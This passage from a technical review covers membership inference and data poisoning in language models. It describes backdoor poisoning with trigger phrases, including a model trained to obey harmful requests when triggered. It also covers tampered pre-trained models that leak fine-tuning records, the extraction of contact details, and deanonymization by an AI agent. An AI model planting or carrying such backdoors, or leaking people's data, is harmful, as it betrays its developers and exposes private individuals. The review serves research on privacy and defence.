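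Neither attack involved membership inference. From the published lists and timetables, the attacker could learn exactly which pages would be collected and, in Wikipedia's case, roughly when. No test on a finished model could reveal that. The researchers also checked two of the image datasets for earlier poisoning by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found nothing malicious. Six of the datasets now come with integrity checks, so the $60 price reflects conditions in 2023.

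Many companies run their own crawlers and don't publish a list of addresses. However, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. The summaries are meant to help people such as copyright holders, but a poisoner would learn more from one than from testing a model on one suspected source after another.

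These summaries also describe past training, so they have the same limitation as a membership test. They don't list individual pages or show which collected pages passed the developer's filters. A membership test could give some information about a small website that the summary leaves out. Even then, whoever runs the site can check its server logs for visits from the developer's crawler, which are more current evidence than last year's model.

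### How many documents a poisoner needs

Knowing a developer's sources in detail would help a poisoner more if the attack required control of a large share of the data. Earlier experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training set. One used 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens of malicious text in a training set of 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

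The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

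Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests but obey them when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Membership inference played no part here either. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can already alter a fixed number of training examples, and in their experiments they added the documents themselves. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Backdoors that produce more complicated behaviour than gibberish may also need more documents.

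Scouting for sources is less valuable when poisoning a model takes only a small, fixed number of pages. Suppose it takes 250, and a developer's filters keep one planted page in ten. A poisoner would need to put 2,500 pages online. If membership tests on the current model led them to sites where one page in five got through, they would need 1,250. The tests would halve the work, but the work was modest to begin with, and the poisoner might have found the same sites from public information.

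Membership inference could help an attacker more with fine-tuning data. Suppose a company retrains its support assistant every month, and its customers don't know whether it trains on their messages. A customer might find out by running a membership test on one of their own old messages, and fine-tuned models are often easier to test than pre-trained ones. Souly and colleagues say attackers could also poison fine-tuning data through the outside contractors who supply some of it, but that researchers have studied the practicality of such attacks less than that of poisoning the public web.

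### Checking whether the planted text got in

A poisoner who tests for their own text has advantages over someone testing for an ordinary web page. They can make the text unusual, plant many copies of it, and hold back similar passages for comparison, much as a publisher can with paired canaries. *OLMo-Detect*'s weak results on web text therefore understate what a poisoner could detect.

However, someone who has planted a backdoor can try the trigger. If it works, they know that the developer used the text and that the model learned from it. A membership test could show only that the developer used it. In Souly and colleagues' models with 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed even though all 100 were members.

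A membership test would be more informative after a failure like that. The poisoner can't tell from the trigger alone whether the developer discarded the documents or the model trained on them without picking up the behaviour. Distinguishing these cases is probably the most specific help membership inference could give a poisoner, but its practical value is unknown.

Another way to confirm uptake doesn't rely on the model memorizing the planted text. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Winter Soldier* for honest data owners who want to know whether a company has trained on their dataset. Before releasing the dataset, the owner adds passages designed to train a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data.

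To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at which tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next. The vocabulary in the experiments had about 49,000 tokens, so a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would have roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of ranking a given secret token in its top 20. The probability that four such tokens, each for a different prompt, would all make the top 20 by chance is about 1 in 36 trillion. Bouaziz and colleagues detected their data in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters when the added passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The owner needs to know the model's architecture and tokenizer.

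In a broad sense, this is also a membership test. It works so well because the owner altered the data beforehand. A malicious contributor could use it to confirm that their data was used in training, but the poisoning itself would make the test reliable.

A brief literature search found no experiment comparing a poisoner who runs membership tests with one who doesn't, though a fuller search might find one. In most studies that combine the two attacks, the poisoning comes first.

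### Poisoning that makes membership easier to infer

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can add a small amount of data to a training set once, and can afterwards only query the finished model. The attacker already has a particular record and wants to know whether it is among the other people's data in the set.

The attacker adds copies of the record with the wrong label. A correctly labelled original contradicts these copies, so its presence or absence has a large effect on the model. The attacker would learn nothing from adding correctly labelled copies, because the model would fit the record whether or not the original was in the data.

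One of the paper's examples is a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, the model's confidence that it was a ship was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training data, and between 99.98% and 100% when it was not. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the picture in the training data and between 0% and 2.4% without it, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had been trained on the picture.

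Across 250 pictures from a standard image dataset, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the true positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that a picture was in the training data, a positive result would have raised that chance to about 41% without poisoning and about 86% with it. Poisoning helped most with the pictures that had been hardest to detect. For the hardest 5%, four mislabelled copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43%.

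The attack suits someone with a few chosen targets better than someone searching a long list of names, because each target needs its own poison. Poisoning all 250 targets at once also lowered the model's accuracy on new pictures from 92% to 88%. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version for an attacker who has no particular target and supplies half the training data, as one of two hospitals training a model together might. It raised the true positive rate across all the other party's records from 9% to 16%, a much smaller gain than from targeting chosen records.

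These membership results are for image classifiers. For language models, the researchers measured how easily an attacker could recover a secret six-digit number from small versions of GPT-2. The attacker knew the passage that came before the number and ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model gave each one. Half the secrets took more than about 9,000 guesses without poisoning, while half took fewer than 230 with 64 poisoned insertions.

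The attacker in that second case had also chosen the passage before the secret, which an outsider could rarely do. When the attacker could add poison but not choose the passage, poisoning reduced the guesswork by a factor of only about 3.5 on average. The models were small and trained on only about 3 million tokens, so the results don't show how much poisoning would help against a commercial model.

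### Tampered pre-trained models

An attacker who has no access to a hospital's records might still supply the model that the hospital fine-tunes on them. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). The attacker downloads a pre-trained model, alters its weights and publishes the result on a site such as Hugging Face. A victim fine-tunes the altered model on private data and offers online access to it, including its token probabilities. The attacker then runs a membership test on records they chose before altering the model.

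For language models, the alteration makes the model memorize the chosen records in advance. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the records that are in the victim's data, while it gradually forgets the others. The researchers tested this with 500 records of personal information, some of which they mixed into Wikipedia text for fine-tuning. For the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4%. The altered model predicted ordinary text as well as the original did, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect it.

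The attacker may not need to know every record in advance. Wen and colleagues report that the tampering also exposed records of the same kind that the attacker had not chosen. They give the true positive rate for these records as 0.664%, but it was almost certainly 66.4%, because the comparison figures beside it are fractions with percent signs added.

*Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) and Pennsylvania State University, reported a different kind of tampering. The attacker trains the model to do badly on distorted versions of the records of interest. When the victim later fine-tunes the model, the model overfits the real records more than it otherwise would. As in the earlier study, the attacker sees only the fine-tuned model's text and loss, not its weights.

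The table gives the results of both studies for personal records. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Study | Members found at 1% FPR, original model | Members found at 1% FPR, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, full | Wen and colleagues | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, LoRA | Wen and colleagues | 2.0% | 32.6% |
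| GPT-Neo 125M, 4-bit QLoRA | Wen and colleagues | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, full | Rashid and colleagues | 19.2% | 61.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | Rashid and colleagues | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit QLoRA | Rashid and colleagues | 6.0% | 9.6% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Wen and colleagues repeated each record ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorization easier, and used a simple loss threshold. The Llama-2 figures come from a stronger test that compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the pre-trained model's. On the untampered Llama-2, this test found 19.2% of members, while a simple loss threshold found 4.8%, so an attacker can get part of what they might hope to gain from tampering by using a better test.

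Tampering also made fine-tuning text easier to recover. Rashid and colleagues gave Llama-2 the first fifth of each of 500 texts from the fine-tuning data and counted how many it completed correctly. Tampering raised the count from 93 to 177 for news summaries and from 8 to 32 for personal records. After tampering, membership was easier to detect for the personal records (AUC of about 0.96) than for the news summaries (about 0.88), yet the model completed far fewer of the personal records correctly.

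Both attacks depend on the victim choosing the tampered model, and neither study tested whether anyone would. Wen and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts over a million models and lets any registered user add more. An organization that downloads a model directly from its original developer would be much harder to reach. The tampering can also be noticeable. In Rashid and colleagues' full fine-tuning test on personal records, perplexity rose from 9.15 to 11.03, about 20%, though they describe the effect on performance as negligible. A victim with no clean model to compare it with might still miss the change.

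In all three studies, the attacker poisons first and tests for membership afterwards. The attacker has to choose targets, or at least the kind of record to target, before the model is trained, when there is no finished model to test.

### Poisoning that makes membership tests wrong

The poisoner may instead want a membership test to give the wrong result. Mangaokar and colleagues consider an honest developer who trains on web data, a third party such as a judge who relies on a membership test, and an adversary who can plant text online. An author with a grudge might want the test to indicate that a company trained on a book it never used. Someone who wanted to discredit a company's fairness audit might want the test to miss records about a minority group that the company did train on.

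Such an adversary exploits the difference between what counts as a copy and what affects the score. Suppose the parties to a lawsuit agree that a text counts as a copy of a passage if the two share any run of seven words. The adversary could plant a text that shares no such run but still teaches the model to predict the passage well. The test would then flag the passage as a member, although it is a non-member under the agreed rule. To make the test miss a member, the adversary could replace a real copy with a text that keeps a single seven-word run but barely lowers the model's loss on the passage.

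The trade-off that Mangaokar and colleagues prove concerns a test's advantage, which here means the average score of members minus the average score of non-members. Their theorem is

advantage without poisoning + advantage with poisoning ≤ δ*

The term δ* measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. Suppose a test gives members an average score of 0.8 and non-members 0.5, an advantage of 0.3. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero and the advantage under poisoning is at most −0.3, so members now score on average at least 0.3 lower than non-members. The larger the test's original advantage, the lower this upper limit is.

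An accurate test may still be hard to fool. If the adversary can't find good imitations, δ* is large and the theorem rules out very little. The proof also assumes the adversary can replace every text in the training data that counts as a copy. That may be realistic for an obscure document on one website, but not for a press release that appears on forty.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models, mainly one with 6.9 billion parameters, on 100,000 passages of Wikipedia text and 500 target records. They replaced one text for each member they wanted to hide and ten for each non-member they wanted to pass off as a member. They tried five standard tests, four definitions of a copy, and two kinds of target record, personal information and news. The AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 without poisoning and from 0.02 to 0.50 with it. The test that compares the target with a reference model illustrates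 the trade-off. On personal records under the seven-word rule, it had the highest AUC before poisoning, 0.65, and the lowest afterwards, 0.09.

An AUC of 0.09 is far from random, so anyone who knew about the poisoning could reverse the test's results and do very well. But a judge would not know, and an adversary who poisoned only a few chosen texts would leave the test working normally on everything else.

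Pooling many texts did not solve the problem. The researchers also ran dataset inference, the method in which a novelist compares her published chapters with unpublished drafts. On personal records under the seven-word rule, the p-value for texts the model had trained on rose from 0.007, which correctly indicated their use, to 0.999 after poisoning. For texts it had not trained on, the p-value fell from 0.952 to below 0.001, which looked like very strong evidence that it had. A court that accepted this second result would have found an innocent developer responsible.

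The tests were weak to begin with, and Mangaokar and colleagues tried the attack only on fine-tuning because of the cost of pre-training. An outsider would find it harder to replace particular passages in a corpus of trillions of tokens than the researchers did in a dataset they controlled. However, an author who wants to incriminate a developer can at least choose what to publish on their own website.

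## Whether membership helps someone steal an identity

Suppose a criminal has a copy of a woman's medical note, tests it against a hospital's language model and correctly concludes that the note was in the training data. The criminal still can't borrow money in her name unless the note already contained the information a lender asks for. They may, however, have learned something else that could hurt her, such as which hospital treated her. Warnings about membership inference often fail to distinguish this loss of privacy from identity theft.

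### From disclosure to impersonation

An attacker can harm a person in the training data in at least four ways, and a membership test contributes something different to each.

| Harm | What the attacker gains | What a membership test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Knowledge that the person belongs to a sensitive group | Can be enough, if the whole group shares the trait |
| Confirmation | Knowledge that a guessed detail is right | Can help to choose between a few versions of a record |
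| Recovery | A contact or account detail the attacker did not have | Can help to sort candidates that come from somewhere else |
| Impersonation | Money, credit or services in the person's name | Nothing directly |

The harm in the rare-disease example is disclosure, and *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models trained only on data from cancer patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not enough to show a privacy risk, especially if the training records carry no names. That is a fair point when the attacker starts with an unnamed record, but removing names from the training data does not stop an attacker who already has a copy of the record with the patient's name on it.

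Only impersonation is identity theft. To get that far, a thief typically needs several things:

- the name of a real person who matches the record
- details that a bank, employer or tax office uses to check identity, such as a date of birth, a national identity number or an account number
- a way past any further checks, such as a code sent to the person's phone
- a way to collect the money or use the service before anyone notices

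Classifying a record as part of a model's training data provides none of these. If a stolen record contains enough information to fool a lender, a thief can use it whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

### The patient-level study of medical AI

The strongest recent evidence of harm to individuals is about disclosure. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, measured how exposed each patient was to membership inference. The models were diagnostic classifiers, not language models. Most were small networks of about 1.5 million parameters that took a scan or a set of measurements and returned probabilities for conditions or outcomes.

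The researchers measured the risk for each of seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin images, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The smallest had 16,523 skin images, and the largest had 418,007 emergency records from 201,213 patients.

1. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. All of a patient's records went in together or stayed out together.
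2. For each record, they fitted one bell curve to the confidence of the models that had trained on it and another to the confidence of those that had not, as LiRA does.
3. They calculated a separate AUC for the record from the two curves.
4. They gave each patient the highest AUC of any of their records, because an attacker who detects one record has detected the patient.

The formula in the third step is

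AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Each μ is an average confidence, each σ is a standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Confidence is on a logit scale, which stretches out differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose models that trained on an unusual mammogram have an average confidence of 4.0, models that didn't have an average of 2.0, and both standard deviations are 0.8. The AUC is then about 0.96. If the averages for an ordinary mammogram are 4.0 and 3.9, with the same standard deviations, its AUC is about 0.54.

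Taking a patient's highest score exaggerates the risk a little. With 100 models in each group, the AUC of a record with no real exposure would vary by about 0.04 by chance. If the errors were independent, a patient with 20 such records would therefore have a highest score of around 0.58 instead of 0.50, a difference much too small to explain scores near 1.

The researchers found a small group of highly vulnerable patients in every dataset, although the attack's overall results were not far from guessing. Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any image with the smallest network, but it reached at least that score for one image in ten (about 1,650 images) with the most exposed of the larger models. The researchers had no patient identifiers for this dataset, so they treated each image as a different person. They also reused training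 settings chosen for the small network, so a large model with its own settings might expose a different number.

### Who was most exposed

To see who faced the greatest risk, the researchers compared the most vulnerable 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared in that group 126% more often than expected. Black patients appeared 31% more often and patients with cancer 18% more often.

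The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were about 8.5 times as common. The researchers had trained the models only to estimate breast density, without labels for suspicious findings.

Small groups were generally more exposed, probably because a model has fewer similar examples to learn from and relies more on each one. But the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate. The researchers also warn that differences in breast density probably confound the racial comparisons in the mammogram data.

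Training 200 models is a way to audit the risk, but an attacker would usually have to work with fewer. In a more realistic test, the researchers attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using RMIA and a single ready-made reference model. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members came from one hospital system and the non-members from another, so these figures don't measure how well the attack would distinguish members from non-members at the same hospital.

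The attacker does not always need the whole record. In the emergency data, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, notes that an attacker might get such details from an earlier breach at a clinic or laboratory. Antipov also cites Moritz Knolle, the study's lead author, who cautions that a successful attack may reveal nothing important if the dataset includes large groups of both healthy and sick people.

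The study's attack does not reveal patients' names. An attacker who starts with an unnamed X-ray can only guess whether it was in the model's training data. Some coverage nonetheless described the finding as something closer to identity theft. In South Korea, *AI 학습 의료 데이터, 사이버 공격에 전방위 취약* (정, 2026) reported that a cyberattack could expose patients' identities.

### How an average hides a few people

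Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest. An average over all users would hide the high risk to that 0.1%, and even the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would barely reflect it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, guessing would find 0.1% of members, and this attack would find about 0.2%. Most readers would conclude that the model was safe, which would be true for 99.9% of users but not for those the attack identifies with certainty.

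The same problem affects the reassuring results on language models. Nemecek and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.54 on a clinical language model, which could mean that every patient has a slight risk or that a few have a severe one. To find out which, researchers would have to train many copies of the model on different patients' data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* suggests extending its method to generative models but warns that this would take substantial computing resources.

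In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) uses a less demanding method to look for people whose details a language model will write out. Maricato took 500 documents from Pythia's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number, gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before each detail, and checked whether any of 32 sampled continuations contained the exact address or number. Maricato also prompted the model with an opening from an unrelated document and discarded any match that appeared in those continuations too, to exclude details that the model produces in any context.

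The model reproduced the detail from 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for telephone numbers. The rate was also about three times as high in code and similar files as in ordinary prose. Yet on a benchmark with well-matched members and non-members, the best score based on sampled text added only 0.009 to the AUC of a blind baseline, a difference that could easily be chance.

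Maricato attributes each leak to the specific document, but the test can't support that claim. If the text before an address gives a person's name and employer, a model may work out the address without having memorized it. Testing with the unrelated opening would not reveal this, because that opening doesn't contain the name. The address could also appear in many other documents. The person's contact detail leaks either way, but it's harder to say how much of the 16.6% comes from memorizing one document.

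Maricato chose documents that were already known to be in the training data, so membership inference played no part in recovering the details.

### Contact details from pre-trained models

Maricato's test assumes that the attacker has the text leading up to the detail. But Makhlouf and colleagues got real email addresses from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by giving it only a blank email header, with empty lines for the sender, recipient and subject. In 5,000 attempts, it produced an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

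It also produced thousands of other strings that looked like addresses. Only 7.5% of the total matched the Enron data, although some of the rest may have been real addresses from elsewhere. When the researchers gave a smaller model prompts such as a request to send an email, it produced 1,632 address-like strings, of which 27 matched. They could count the matches because they had the training data.

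An outsider might use a membership score to sort the real addresses from the invented ones, but Makhlouf and colleagues did not try this, and a spammer could email every address anyway. Most of the people exposed had addresses that were repeated many times, often because they were in an email signature that other people quoted in replies. Across all the experiments, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times.

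### Contact details from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models can output details that appear far less often. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on Enron emails, including 2,000 target emails that contained phone numbers. They gave each model the text before each phone number and had it generate the continuation.

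| Times the email appeared in the fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The first row may overstate the risk to a number that appears only once, because the table counts copies of the email, and the same number could also be in other emails from the same person. The models may also have been trained on some of the numbers before fine-tuning, since the Enron emails have been public for years.

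Membership inference helps sort the right numbers from the wrong ones. The probability the model assigned to each number separated them with an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.64 for a blind baseline. More elaborate membership scores added little or nothing.

For 1,000 emails that appeared once in the Llama model's data, the attacker would get 335 correct phone numbers and 665 wrong ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 5% of the wrong numbers would keep about 196 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones, raising the share that are correct from 34% to about 86%. This is a real gain for an attacker who wants a reliable list, although they could also check a number by dialling it.

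Recovery rates can be high when the attacker has even more of the text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides. In the worst case, the attacker has a whole Enron email except for the missing detail, which the model can fill in without a membership test. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on the emails raised exact recovery from 1.4% to 40.5% for email addresses and from 0.3% to 28.9% for phone numbers.

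### Starting from a name

An identity thief is more likely to start with a person's name than with most of a private email. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested starting from a name in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, using medical and legal conversations. The questions came from real online forums, but the researchers invented the names and personal details, so no model could have learned these in pre-training. The invented details often appeared in more than one conversation.

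Their attack ranks possible answers by how much the person's name raises their probability:

score = log p(answer | prompt with the name) − log p(answer | general prompt)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a log-probability of −3 and Boise −4 with the name, and −2.5 and −7 without it. Subtracting the second value from the first for each city gives −0.5 for Chicago and +3 for Boise, so the attacker guesses Boise. The subtraction corrects for Chicago being a common answer, much as a reference model does in membership inference. The researchers used it for cities and dates of birth but not for email addresses, which depend heavily on the name.

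The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses for the medical conversations. The model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the attacker knew only the name.

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model could already guess many of the cities and email addresses before it was trained on these people's data, so only the increase is evidence of a leak. With five guesses instead of 50, the attacker got 4.6% of the email addresses and 2.5% of the cities.

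The date of birth would be the most useful of the three for impersonation, but the attack rarely recovered it. Even when the attacker had the person's whole conversation with the personal details removed, the rate was only about 2.6%, and some of that may come from clues to the person's age. Picking 50 different dates at random from a 60-year span would include the right one about 0.2% of the time. The attack could do better on larger models. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's situation and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the recovery rate for email addresses by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter model.

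The attack also worked on a commercial model. After Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations, an attacker with a name and 50 guesses could find 13.2% of the email addresses, up from 5.5%.

In all these tests, the researchers assumed that the target was in the fine-tuning data. An attacker with only a name has no conversation to run a membership test on. They could try the attack on every name on a list and look for answers the model seemed to give with high confidence, but the study did not measure how well that would work.

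### Working out who someone is

Language models can also reveal things about people who were never in their training data. In one form of attribute inference, an attacker pastes someone's posts into a prompt and asks the model what they suggest about the writer. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a post that mentions a roundabout near "the Industrial Area", the price of karak (a spiced tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. From this, a model can guess that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 30. They tested ten models on 525 invented conversations. Larger models usually guessed better than smaller ones from the same family, but one 13-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones.

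Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, went on to find the person's name. They selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search tried to identify each user from a summary of their posts. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

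People who publicly link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had conducted with scientists and published with some details removed. They chose 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent gave 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be right but couldn't fully verify this.

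Lermen and colleagues ran no membership tests. They used the model to read and search, so it didn't matter whether the person's posts were in its training data. Their agent found the name behind an anonymous account, which a thief needs and a membership test can't provide. But a name and a job history are usually not enough to pass a bank's checks. The more immediate dangers are harassment, stalking and fraud aimed at a particular person.

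### Credentials in public datasets

A thief who wants personal data in bulk may not need to question a model. Truffle Security, which sells software that searches for leaked passwords and keys, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company found 6,003 datasets containing 221,303 working credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that let a program into an account or database.

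One of the credentials gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the company estimates covered about 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. That would be a little over a kilobyte per person, enough for a name, an address and several other details. The company has an interest in making leaked credentials sound alarming, and it has deferred its evidence for this estimate to a later post.

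Much of what the scan found was less serious. Many of the databases behind the 8,594 working logins it found seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the typical MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. The company checked the databases' size without reading their contents. Other finds could be more useful to criminals. Some of the 8,557 working keys to Google cloud services belonged to projects that seemed to involve healthcare or payments. Another 2,470 keys were for sending email from organizations' own domains, which would make a fraudulent message look genuine.

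The files were public, and a search program could recognize the credentials by their format and test whether they worked, so finding them didn't require membership inference. In one case, someone had pasted code into a chatbot, and the code contained a key linked to a Brazilian lending company. A public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, and others copied it about 18 times. The key was exposed because people published the training data, and it would have been just as exposed if no one had trained a model on the data.

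Someone with access to an exposed database of birth dates or diagnoses would gain very little from learning whether one of its records was in a model's training set. A single database like this can remain useful to thieves for years because nobody can cancel a date of birth or a diagnosis. A leaked key is easier to deal with because the company that issued it can cancel it, even though removing it from public files doesn't remove the copies.

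### Fraud and extortion with a confirmed record

The best argument that membership inference contributes to crimes against individuals is that it could make a lie or a threat more convincing. Suppose a fraudster has a stolen list of patients and learns that one of them was in the training data for a model built from an HIV clinic's records. The fraudster could call the patient, pretend to be from the clinic, and mention the treatment there to sound more believable. The patient might then reveal account details that weren't on the list. A blackmailer who learned the same fact could threaten to tell the patient's employer.

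Unlike the blackmail, the phone call could lead to identity theft, but the thief would get the necessary details from the victim. In both cases, the membership test would show the criminal whom to contact and what to say.

How much a membership test would help depends on how rare the members are and how much time or money each attempt takes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people on the list attended the clinic, and the test has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 50 of the clinic's patients and 99 other people, so about a third of the people flagged would be patients, compared with 1% of the whole list. That could save a lot of work for a thief who makes each call in person, but much less for one who can send 10,000 emails at almost no cost.

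The criminal would also need access to the clinic's model and enough of each patient's record to run the test. A stolen medical record often names the clinic or the diagnosis already, and the criminal would then learn nothing new from the test. The test is most useful when the stolen record is something like a set of routine blood results, which reveals little on its own, and the model was trained on records from a narrow group of patients.

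None of the studies described here measured whether a confirmed membership result makes fraud or extortion more likely to succeed. A simulated fraud exercise with volunteers could measure this by giving some callers membership results and others only the stolen list. It should also include callers who guess that the person attended the clinic, since a criminal can make the same claim without running any test.

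## Which defences break the chain, and at what cost

Differential privacy is the only defence that sets a mathematical limit on how well any membership test can do, including tests not yet invented. It makes the finished model depend very little on any single training record. Other measures have smaller drawbacks, but each still allows some attacks to succeed.

### Training with differential privacy

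Developers usually apply differential privacy to language models through DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step runs as follows.

1. The developer draws a random batch of examples and computes the gradient g for each one separately.
2. They clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if its overall length exceeds a fixed limit C.
3. They add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, in proportion to C, to the total.
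4. They divide the result by the batch size and use it to adjust the weights.

The clipping rule is

clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)

Suppose C, the maximum gradient length, is 1. A routine discharge summary's gradient, with a length of 0.5, stays the same, while the gradient from a note about a very rare disease is scaled down from 20 to 1. Clipping limits how far the unusual note can move the weights, and the noise hides whether the note was in the training data. The model can still learn what many examples have in common, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. That is why developers who train this way use very large batches.

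Two numbers describe the guarantee. The privacy budget ε is stricter when it is smaller, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For any two training sets that differ by one record, and for any outcome,

Pr(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without it) + δ

One possible outcome is that an attacker flags the record as a member. The probability of that outcome is the true positive rate if the record was in the data and the false positive rate if it wasn't, so

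TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table applies this at a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | Most members any attack can find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a cap of 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The same reasoning applied to unflagged records gives a cap of 99.97%, which is hardly better. These are upper bounds, so a model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

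If we ignore δ, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, an attacker who initially thought membership was 0.1% likely could raise that estimate to no more than about 0.7%, while one who started at 50% could reach 88%. A strict budget therefore protects a person least when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that their data was used.

The same inequality limits extraction, where even a loose budget can be useful. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in a single record. A model that never trained on the record would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the number on a given attempt. At ε = 8, training on the record could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 3.4 million, plus δ. A company that wants to protect account numbers, and doesn't mind if people learn whose records it used, could therefore accept a much looser budget than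 a clinic that needs to keep its patient list secret.

### The cost in a working model

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it pre-trained from scratch with differential privacy (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To show how this strict privacy budget affects performance, the table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

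| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
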